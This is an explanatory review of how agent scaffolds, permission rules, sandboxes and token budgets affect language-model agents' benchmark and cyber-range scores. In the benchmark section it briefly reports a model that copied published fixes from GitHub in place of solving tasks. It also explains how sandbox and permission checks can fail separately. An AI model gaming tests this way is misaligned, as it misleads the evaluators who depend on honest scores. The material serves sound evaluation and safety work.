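# How agent scaffolding and tool access change what language models can safely do

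## What surrounds a language model when it acts as an agent

A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. The model only turns text into more text, so ordinary software around it opens files, runs programs and reaches websites. This software, called a scaffold or harness, also limits what the agent may access and determines when it stops to ask a person. The scaffold's design affects how well the agent works and how much harm a mistake can do. One practical question is therefore whether a model in a weaker scaffold can safely work with less supervision.

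*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. It treats "scaffold" and "harness" as near-synonyms, but where it distinguishes them, the scaffold is the core code and the harness is the finished product built on it. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), makes the same division between the model and what surrounds it. The model reasons and proposes actions, while the scaffold determines what information reaches the model, which actions it can take, where notes and results are kept between steps, and how errors are detected.

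Mini-SWE-agent, a research scaffold in the Barbaste study, has roughly 100 lines of code, while some commercial products run to a million. It consists of a loop, one tool (the command line), a list of past messages, and limits on cost and number of steps. Its published scores on a standard coding test are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, although the figures come from different models and dates. Much of the extra code in the large products is for safety controls, error recovery and cost management, whereas mini-SWE-agent's only safety controls are its two limits. A small scaffold may therefore be nearly as capable as a large one but have far fewer built-in checks.

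### One bug fix, step by step

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a small worked example in its developer guide *How the agent loop works*. A programmer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is one file in a larger project.

The scaffold adds that sentence to a much longer text before sending it to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what this text contains in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The text includes general instructions and a list of tools, with a name, a description and the expected inputs for each. It also includes a description of the sandbox, the enforced boundary around the agent's commands, and instructions on when to ask the user for permission. The current folder comes next, and the programmer's request comes last.

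The model then generates either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that specifies a tool and its inputs. In Anthropic's example, the first tool call specifies the command line as the tool and the command that runs the project's tests as the input. The command has not run yet, and the scaffold can still discard it.

The scaffold then checks the tool call against its permission rules, which allow some actions, hold others until a person approves them, and refuse the rest. If the call is refused, the model receives a rejection message in place of the result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

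If the rules allow the command, the scaffold runs it, ideally inside a sandbox. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides, so tools that a user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own limits. A permission check and a sandbox can also fail separately, as Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) explain in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*. An agent inside an intact sandbox can still delete the files it is supposed to be working on if the permission rules let it, and a cautious approval rule will not stop a program that has already escaped the sandbox.

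The tests run and three fail. The scaffold adds that output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. On the second turn, the model requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file. On the third, it requests an edit and then another test run, and all three tests pass. On the fourth, it writes a short message saying that it has fixed the bug. Because the message contains no tool call, the scaffold stops.

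Longer jobs can create a safety problem because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, and every result makes the conversation longer. When the conversation nears the limit, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary, which may leave out instructions from early in the session. Anthropic therefore advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the scaffold inserts with every request. The model may still not follow them, since they are only text that it reads. Gertler and colleagues separate such guidance from enforced permission rules because a mandatory check can't be left to the model's discretion.

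Scaffolds also need stopping rules for runs that go badly. Anthropic's developer kit can cap the number of turns or the money spent, but it sets neither cap by default. A cap of two tool-using turns would have ended the example above before the edit. *ReAct Agent* describes the standard agent of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. This agent runs until the model calls a special "submit" tool. AISI chose this design because models sometimes write that they are about to use a tool and then don't use it, and a simpler loop would treat that as the end of the job. But a stuck agent may never submit, so in *Agent Basics* AISI tells testers to always set a limit on messages, tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) or time.

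When the loop ends, the programmer reviews the work. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a similar small job in which the agent makes its edit, runs the tests and hands over the result for the person to check. A wrong edit is easy to undo. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the company's coding agent saves a copy of each file before changing it, but those copies can't reverse actions on remote systems such as databases or live websites.

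### Four scaffold designs

METR, a research non-profit that estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete on their own, compared four scaffolds in February 2026. The simplest is ReAct, in which the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats, as in the bug fix above. ReAct is also the most common design, and AISI recommends it as the baseline for judging more complex scaffolds. AISI warns that hand-tuned scaffolds often struggle to beat it across varied tasks.

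Triframe, which METR built, uses several model calls to choose each action, while ReAct uses one. An "advisor" first suggests a strategy. Several "actors" then propose next actions in parallel, several "raters" compare the proposals, and the scaffold executes only the one with the highest rating. Each role is a subagent, a separate run of a model with its own instructions. In the bug fix, one actor might propose running the tests and another might propose opening auth.ts first. The rating step helps the agent choose well, but nobody reviews the chosen action for safety unless the scaffold has a separate step for that.

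Codex closely resembles ReAct. It runs a single loop that takes actions in sequence, but has a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code, Anthropic's product, also has a simple main loop, but its main agent can start subagents at any time to search through code or to plan. Each subagent normally begins with a fresh conversation, and the main agent receives only its final response. Both products give the model far more elaborate instructions than ReAct or Triframe do, including directions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each company has also tuned its scaffold for its own models.

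The two products are also designed for use with a person present. METR ran them without one, and OpenAI's GPT-5 model in Codex often ended its runs with a report to a nonexistent user, offering for instance to "commit these changes to git" (record them in the project's history). METR suspects that the lack of dialogue may have put the model in an unfamiliar situation.

METR found no statistically significant difference between the commercial scaffolds and a plain loop on long tasks for the two models it tested. However, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that the choice of scaffold alone could change one model's accuracy on a different test by as much as 28 percentage points.

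### Capability, tool access and supervision

People who argue about whether an agent is safe tend to conflate capability, tool access and supervision. Capability is what the model can achieve. Tool access is what the agent can technically do or reach, such as files, a command line, passwords and the internet. Supervision is any checking of the agent by people or other software. A developer can change any one of these without changing the others.

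A very capable model can still have narrow access. If its tools can only read and search files, it may find a subtle bug that experienced programmers have missed for years, but it cannot change the code. Developers can set up this restriction incorrectly. In Anthropic's kit, listing a tool as "allowed" means only that the agent may use it without asking. Unlisted tools remain available, subject to permission. To make an agent read-only, a developer has to block the other tools explicitly or choose a mode that refuses everything not on the list.

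Suppose a company gives a small model the password to the live database its customers depend on and asks it to delete some old test records. The model might fail most coding tests, but it could still do damage with one careless delete command, and the saved copies that protect a programmer's files do not cover a remote database. Almost all the potential harm here comes from the password. A weak model may even be riskier than a strong one because it is more likely to get the command wrong.

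The last case is a capable model with broad access and a person who reviews every change. Claude Code comes close to this in its Manual mode, in which the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. According to Anthropic, the agent can do anything the user could do from the command line. Review does not reduce the model's capability or access, so the protection depends on how carefully the person checks each step before it happens.

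These properties influence one another. Wider access usually lets a model achieve more. For example, an agent that can run tests will fix more bugs than one that can only read. Gertler and colleagues note that tighter sandbox isolation limits what the agent's actions can affect, but also cuts the agent off from an environment it may need. Permission rules can govern both access and supervision. A rule that forbids an action narrows what the agent can do, whereas a rule that requires approval keeps the action available and brings in a reviewer.

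### How coding and security tests keep score

The standard tests of agents measure capability. Their designers fix the tool access in advance, and a person rarely intervenes during a run.

In a coding benchmark, the agent has to repair a real software project. The best known, SWE-bench, takes its problems from bug reports and requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the human fix, then writes a patch. The testers apply the patch and check that the tests that failed because of the bug now pass. They also rerun tests that passed before, to catch patches that break something else. A model's score is the share of problems it solves.

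Much of the published work on scaffolds uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 hand-checked problems from 12 projects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed", and in February 2026 OpenAI announced in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that it had stopped reporting results because they increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. This is a serious problem for comparing two models, but it should matter less for comparing two scaffolds around the same model, since the model has memorised the same material in both runs.

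A capture-the-flag exercise tests a single security skill. The testers hide a "flag", a string of characters in a known format, inside a deliberately vulnerable system, and the agent has to find and exploit the weakness to retrieve it. Scoring is simple because it only requires checking whether the submitted answer contains the right string, but the scaffold still affects the result. One example agent in AISI's documentation gets three submissions per challenge, so it can try again after a wrong first answer. For its own suite of narrow security tasks, AISI reports an average success rate over repeated attempts. For instance, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, 2026) used five attempts at each of 70 tasks.

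A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent must chain many steps into one complete attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The same set of runs can produce quite different headline numbers, depending on the measure. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's model completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) instead groups the steps into nine milestones and scores progress by those. A month after the first result, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

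A partial score on a range is hard to interpret. If a run stalls at step 11, for example, the model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan, and AISI points out that the record of steps alone doesn't show which. A full score shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network once it has a way in. But the ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI says it cannot tell whether the same model would succeed against a well-defended network.

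## How much the scaffold changes a model's score

Passing a test shows that a model can do the task, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because a better tool, a clearer instruction or a higher spending limit might have let it pass. Testers call the search for such improvements elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a particular setup and the score it could get in the best one. Nobody knows what the best setup is, so researchers usually estimate the gap by comparing the model's scores with a plain scaffold and with the strongest one available.

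For this reason a measured score is a lower bound on what the model can do. According to Starace, METR treats its own results this way, and it spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and put less work into the rest. People who assess risk need an upper bound instead. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the score a model will achieve, and calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". For example, a model's failure to break into a practice network is reassuring only if the testers can argue that the model would also have failed with a better scaffold.

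A pass can also mislead when the agent looks up the answer instead of working it out. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that copied published fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When GitHub was blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Treating a score as a lower bound therefore assumes that the testers have blocked such shortcuts.

### Early estimates of the gap

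In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to put scaffolds, tools and prompting tricks on a single scale by estimating how much more training compute would give the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C scores as well with an add-on as a model trained with a larger amount C′ scores without it, the add-on's "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the add-on improves the score as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would.

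Davidson and colleagues estimated how many times more training compute a model would need to match the improvement from each technique. Most techniques scored above 5, and some above 20. Their one estimate for an agent scaffold was more than 10 on a programming test, at about 80 times the running cost. They based these estimates on other people's papers and did not have high confidence in any single one. Because outsiders can add such improvements cheaply after a model's release, they suggested that developers might want a "safety buffer", with protective measures that start at a capability level below the dangerous one.

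METR (2024) compared the effects of post-training and better scaffolding on 195 tasks, using versions of GPT-4. OpenAI's post-training raised a simple agent's success rate by 26 percentage points. METR then tried to improve the scaffold with more tools, better prompts and a version that generated eight possible actions at each step and took the highest rated. These changes raised the success rate by 8 points, from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Two public scaffolds of the time did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, which suggests that changing the scaffold could lower a score more easily than raise it.

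*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) reports a much larger gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified. The model solved about 33% of the tasks in a deliberately simple scaffold, which had a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The best public scaffold known to use the same model had reached 62.2%. The paper calls the first figure low elicitation and the second high elicitation.

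The 29-point difference has several possible causes. According to Pimpale and colleagues, the top scaffolds typically let the model do more computation per task, and many include knowledge of the benchmark itself, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and trying again. They forecast a smaller gap for Cybench, a benchmark of security tasks, and thought this was likely because far fewer people had worked on raising scores there. A small gap on a new benchmark may therefore only mean that little effort has gone into raising its scores so far.

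### Studies that found large effects

Leaderboard entries from two teams can differ in more than the scaffold, so comparing them doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect. Starace tried to isolate it in the GAIA study that produced the 28-point difference mentioned earlier. GAIA is a set of questions that require a general assistant to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. Starace registered the hypotheses and methods before collecting data, then ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. The benchmark's easiest level supplied 53 of the questions, and the next level supplied the other 86.

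One scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the planner split up the task, the actor carried out each part, and the rater reviewed progress. The planner-then-executor scaffold had the model write a complete plan without any tools, then passed that plan to a fresh conversation where tools were available.

The 28 points come from Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it answered 56% correctly in the ReAct loop and 84% in the planner-actor-rater scaffold. This figure excludes runs that ended early because Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that the testing software could not read. These errors mostly affected Opus and Sonnet on the harder questions in the two more elaborate scaffolds. If the excluded runs count as failures, the gap falls to 14 points. Excluding them seems fairer, since the scaffolds did not cause the errors, but it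 could also remove some of the harder questions from one side of the comparison.

The scaffolds also differed in their tools. Starace ran the ReAct loop unmodified, with a web browser and no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Opus had similar scores in those two scaffolds, both well above its ReAct score, so the study cannot show how much of the 28-point gap came from planning and review and how much from the different tools. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to control costs, contrary to the registered plan. A separate planning stage may help more when a model can't reason at length by itself, so the gap might be smaller in normal use.

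Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. On two of the benchmarks, they compared a scaffold designed for the benchmark with a general-purpose one, using the same models. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where the agent has to reproduce the results of published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

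Kapoor and colleagues also report that two agents on a web-browsing benchmark differed ninefold in cost but by only two points in accuracy. The agents used different models as well as different scaffolds, so the difference in cost can't be attributed to the scaffolds alone. The researchers had to discard one specialised scaffold because its built-in examples included questions from the test.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed data from the same leaderboard, which by then covered 18 models. In the most extreme cases, switching from the general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so these switches saved as much as roughly two years of falling prices. When they predicted an agent's accuracy from its cost and the benchmark, adding the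 identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding that of the model.

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons all depend on the baseline. Their baseline is a general-purpose scaffold in which the model has to write Python code for every action, including a web search. The specialised scaffolds might look better or worse against a different baseline, and they may also be overfitted to their benchmarks. On GAIA, the specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others.

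Results are similar on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. *How good is your harness?* used a statistical method to separate the effects of model and scaffold on the benchmark's scores, and found that picking the best scaffold raised scores about as much as picking the best model.

### Studies that found small effects

Several other controlled comparisons have found little difference, at least in accuracy. In the comparison described earlier, METR measured how each scaffold affected a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. To check how much the result depended on the choice of tasks, METR drew many random samples from its data and repeated the comparison in each. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half.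 GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe, METR's own scaffold, but not strongly enough to rule out chance.

METR looked for reasons the commercial products might have been at a disadvantage. It read transcripts of tasks on which the products did much worse and corrected the scoring where a stray space or line break had disqualified a right answer. It also raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the preliminary result barely changed. METR still thinks small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could make both products moderately better at working alone.

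*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, on 50 command-line tasks. With the same model, the pass rates of any two scaffolds differed by 0 to 8 points. The amount of text the agents processed varied far more. With one of the models, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used about 28,000 tokens for each task it solved, while OpenCode used about 1.15 million, about 40 times as many.

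With the model MiniMax M2.5, Goose passed 19 of 50 tasks (38%) and OpenCode passed 23 (46%). The 8-point difference is only four tasks, so a test this small shows little about which scaffold is better. Vats and Golev give a 95% confidence interval that runs from Goose scoring 18 points lower to no difference.

Only tasks that one scaffold passed and the other failed help to tell the two apart, and OpenCode came out four ahead on those. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if there were just four such tasks and OpenCode passed all of them. If the scaffolds were equally good, each of these tasks would be like a coin toss, and the chance of all four going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. If OpenCode had instead won five and lost one, the chance of a split at least that lopsided would be about 22%. Both figures are above the 5% threshold that researchers usually use before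 they call a difference real.

Dan and colleagues used far more tasks, running three models with publicly available weights, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of their benchmark. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The task accounted for 32% of the variation in results, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation from run to run. Token use again varied more than accuracy, with Kimi K3 using twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in a scaffold called Pi.

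This finding conflicts less with Gundlach and colleagues' than it seems to, because the two analyses address different questions. Gundlach and colleagues first adjusted for cost, which probably absorbed part of the difference between models, because better models tend to be more expensive. Dan and colleagues compared three scaffolds that all worked well, with models that solved between 84% and 98% of the tasks, so no scaffold had much room to raise the score.

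### Comparing a scaffold with a second run

Two runs of the same model in the same scaffold will also give different scores, because agents vary in what they do from run to run. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used this variation as the baseline for judging differences between scaffolds. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed.

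On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. No scaffold was consistently best, and on a separate set of 445 scored tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models was 0.2 points. The evidence for individual models is less precise, and Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between two scaffolds in eight of twelve comparisons.

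In their first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a significant difference on a standard test. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. A researcher who had done only the second run could have published a false finding that the scaffold affected the score.

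Liu and Han found some real effects, but their direction varied by model. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set of tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds. The likely cause was a limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code prompted the model to continue when it hit this limit, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended at the limit failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent, and the lead was similar in both runs. Someone who chose a scaffold based on one model's results could easily pick the wrong one for another model.

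The differences in cost were larger and depended just as much on the model. On the hard tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost 8% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. The extra spending on GLM-5.3-Flash did not detectably improve its pass rate. Costs differed partly because scaffolds send different amounts of fixed text with every request, about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

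Two studies of other kinds of work also found that the model mattered more than the scaffold. *BC-Bench* (2026) tested bug fixing in a specialised language for business software, with 101 tasks and five runs of each. Both comparisons between models reached statistical significance, but neither of the two comparisons between scaffolds (Claude Code and GitHub Copilot) did. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on 36 tasks in AI research and development, and the models ranked in the same order in all three scaffold settings. The scaffold affected a model's average over three attempts slightly more than its best attempt, which suggests that it mainly affected consistency.

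### Why the results differ

The studies disagree in large part because they compared different things. The effect can look huge when a comparison includes a scaffold that barely works. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. That 54-point gap mostly reflects whether the connection was complete. The AutoGPT and LangChain agents that METR tested in 2024 may be milder cases of the same problem. When every scaffold in a comparison is competent, as in the studies by Dan and colleagues and by Liu and Han, scores usually differ by a few points.

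A scaffold's effect also depends on the type of task, which an average can hide. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared scaffolds made by the model's own developer with a neutral one called deepagents, on 80 tasks that were either private or newer than the models' documented training data. On average, the developer's scaffold scored 1.25 points lower than deepagents with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.25 points higher with GPT-5.5. But the Opus average combines two larger differences that nearly cancel out when weighted by the number of tasks. Anthropic's scaffold scored 9.0 points lower on the 61 tasks that involved repairing an existing project and 23.7 points higher on the 19 tasks from programming contests.

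Arjmandi warns that this split was identified only after the data had been examined, so it needs a fresh test. The contest result also rests on just 19 tasks, and its confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 44.7 points. The 80 tasks were also chosen to favour ones on which the two developers' systems had disagreed. Even so, the pattern offers one possible explanation for the conflicting results in the literature, since quite different scaffolds may work best for GAIA's web research, contest puzzles and software repair.

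A model trained inside its developer's own scaffold may become dependent on it and do worse in others. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on recordings from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while the same models without this training varied far less between scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that a similar effect explains Claude models' unusually good CORE-Bench results in Claude Code, but they say their data cannot confirm it.

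Direct tests on leading models have found little advantage. METR and Arjmandi found none on average. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the other two scaffolds on their larger set of tasks, but the difference was not significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. On the 45 hard tasks, it had no lead. The 29-point loss may therefore be better evidence about narrow training than about the large commercial models, whose developers have reason to make them work in their customers' software.

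Tight limits make the scaffold more important. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model eight minutes per attempt and a context window of 20,480 tokens, which could hold only a small part of a long job. One version of the scaffold kept the full conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The model fully solved 43 of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. The same changes, without retuning, also helped three other models.

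Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, gave four models context windows of between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and varied how the scaffold handled old material. Managing this material helped most in the smallest windows, chiefly because it stopped runs from ending when the text no longer fitted. Some of the methods were more complicated than necessary. One let the model retrieve old results that the scaffold had removed, but the models rarely used it and accuracy did not improve.

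Time limits affect the score in a different way. In Arjmandi's study, the testing software, which was separate from the scaffolds, cancelled any run longer than 20 minutes. Of the 81 cancelled runs, 22 had already produced a correct fix. Arjmandi counted these 22 as solved, but counting every timeout as a failure would have lowered the score for the same work. Token budgets raise the same problem in security tests.

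Some apparent scaffold effects may come from the computer that ran the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running the same model, scaffold and tasks with different amounts of memory and processing power. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit on these resources than with the benchmark's recommended amounts strictly enforced.

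Giving agents up to about three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score. With more than that, agents began to solve tasks they could not solve before. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of standard software packages. If the machine has little memory, it fails during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models avoid the problem by writing the mathematics from scratch. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, increasing memory fivefold raised the score by only 1.54 points.

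Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. Many differences between competent scaffolds are smaller than that. Controlled studies reduce differences in setup by running everything on similar machines, but they don't always remove them. Arjmandi's tests of GPT-5.5 in Codex, for instance, ran with less memory than the tests in the neutral scaffold.

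### Whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold

The data did not support Starace's registered prediction that a stronger model would need less help from its scaffold. Starace expected such a model to plan for itself, recover from its own mistakes and make do with basic tools, so that its score in a plain scaffold would be close to its real ability. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds. The first two columns of figures leave out the runs that the software fault ended.

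| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions | Harder questions, with broken runs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the three Claude models follow the prediction. Haiku, the smallest, depends heavily on the scaffold, and Opus, the largest, hardly at all. This pattern disappears on the harder questions. A simple explanation is that Opus could answer most of the easy questions in any scaffold, but the hard ones were difficult enough for the scaffold to matter. GPT-5.5 is also very capable, yet its results barely changed between scaffolds, so the company that made a model seems to matter at least as much as the model's capability.

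Starace's result is good evidence that more capable models don't always depend less on the scaffold. It is weaker evidence that they depend on it more, because the broken runs and the difference in tools affected the Opus figure most.

The main evidence for a large scaffold effect comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. The report compares the SWE-bench results of each period's best model in a simple ReAct loop with those of the best combination of model and outside scaffold. The scaffolds' advantage was greatest in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%. For much of the period, a new model in a simple loop did not match the best agent built on the previous generation. In the most recent results, the gap was starting to narrow.

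AISI does not conclude that scaffolds are losing their value. Scores near the top of a benchmark have to converge because there is little room left to rise, and scaffold builders need time to catch up with each new model. Later results on similar tests have the same problem. Claude Opus 5.5 passes 93% to 95% of tasks in all three of Liu and Han's scaffolds, which may mean that the model no longer needs a good scaffold, or only that the tasks are now too easy to reveal a difference. On their 45 hardest tasks, it passed 36 to 38 in every scaffold. This is better evidence for the first explanation, although a set that small can miss a difference of several tasks.

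Fan and colleagues found that a scaffold's effect on a model's score can depend on which part of the scaffold one changes. A tool for keeping a written plan helped weaker models solve more tasks because it kept them working long enough to attempt a fix. Stronger models solved about the same number with or without it, but the plan made them cheaper to run by cutting out repeated checks after an edit. Ready-made tools for reading and editing files also helped models that were poor at using the command line. The others did well with the command line alone, at lower cost. These results fit the idea that stronger models need less support, but the study covered only four models, all with publicly available weights, and only coding or command-line tasks.

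*It's Not the Capability* (2026) tested the idea across a wider range of models in 432 runs and found no steady decline. One leading chat model did best with a light scaffold, while a leading model built for extended reasoning did best with a strict one. A very small model was as stable across scaffolds as much stronger open models. Each group had too few models to establish a new rule about chat and reasoning models, but the results add counterexamples to the old one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that scaffold effects on safety benchmarks also vary between models. A tester therefore can't tell from a model's overall strength alone how far a plain scaffold understates what it can do.

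## How token budgets change results on security tasks

A scaffold's stopping rule can determine whether an agent passes a test. An agent that reaches its cap on tokens, turns, time or money just before it finds the flag gets the same zero as one that never found a way in. The cap is therefore part of the test setup, along with the tools and prompts. *CT0* (2026) warns that a Cybench score, from the set of security tasks mentioned earlier, "measures the budget as much as the model" if the testers do not disclose the budget.

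Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Security testers usually limit it with a token budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study by AISI researchers, the budget covers everything the model reads and writes. Because the scaffold sends the whole conversation with every request, the same text counts again on each turn.

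If each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, the tenth request uses about 20,000 tokens and the fiftieth about 100,000, so a total budget of 2.5 million tokens runs out during the fiftieth turn. AISI's setup makes much longer runs practical by summarising older material once the conversation passes 130,000 tokens.

### One long run or several short ones

A tester with 50 million tokens for a task can use them all in one run or divide them among ten runs of 5 million each. In a single long run, the agent works serially and can explore, notice a mistake and go back. Parallel runs each start from nothing, and the tester counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds.

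Parallel attempts help when success depends partly on luck. If a short run succeeds 10% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Parallel attempts do not help if the task needs 30 million tokens and every run stops before that. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies little from run to run on a logarithmic scale. A short run is therefore unlikely to finish a long task by luck, and many short runs are a poor substitute for a long one.

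The AISI researchers measured this trade-off on five benchmarks outside security. They compared one run that used the whole budget with ten runs that shared it. Splitting the budget raised the average score by 28 points on HealthBench, which tests medical advice, and by 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The gains on the coding benchmarks were smaller, 3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 6 on Terminal-Bench, and appeared only when the total budget was near its maximum. One of the newest models, Claude Opus 4.6, did worse on Terminal-Bench when its budget was split. The researchers did not run this comparison on security tasks, which probably resemble the coding benchmarks more closely because the agent works on a live system that keeps the effects of earlier steps.

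### Capability as a curve

Testers can avoid choosing a single budget by giving the agent a large one and recording when each run first succeeds. If κᵢ is the number of tokens that run i had used when it succeeded, the score at a budget of t tokens is

S(t) = (number of runs with κᵢ ≤ t) ÷ (total number of runs).

Suppose a model attempts a task five times. Four runs succeed, after 1, 4, 12 and 40 million tokens, and the fifth never does. The score is then 20% with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per run, 40% with 10 million and 80% with 50 million, although the model and scaffold are the same in each case.

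A small-budget score read off a long run matches the score from a separate short run only if the agent's behaviour does not depend on how much budget it expects to have (METR, 2026). An agent that knows its limit might work differently, just as a person with a day to finish a job works differently from one with a week. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is in practice.

If a model's score is still rising at the largest token budget tested, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do. If the score has leveled off, more tokens in the same scaffold would probably add little, although a different scaffold might still raise it.

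On AISI's security tasks, the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase in tokens adds 25 points, or about 5.4 per doubling. If the trend continued, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

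Success on individual tasks changes much more sharply with token budget than the smooth average does. Jorgensen and colleagues model each task with an S-shaped curve, in which success is rare below a certain budget and common above it. That threshold differs between tasks, so a larger budget makes success common on another group of them.

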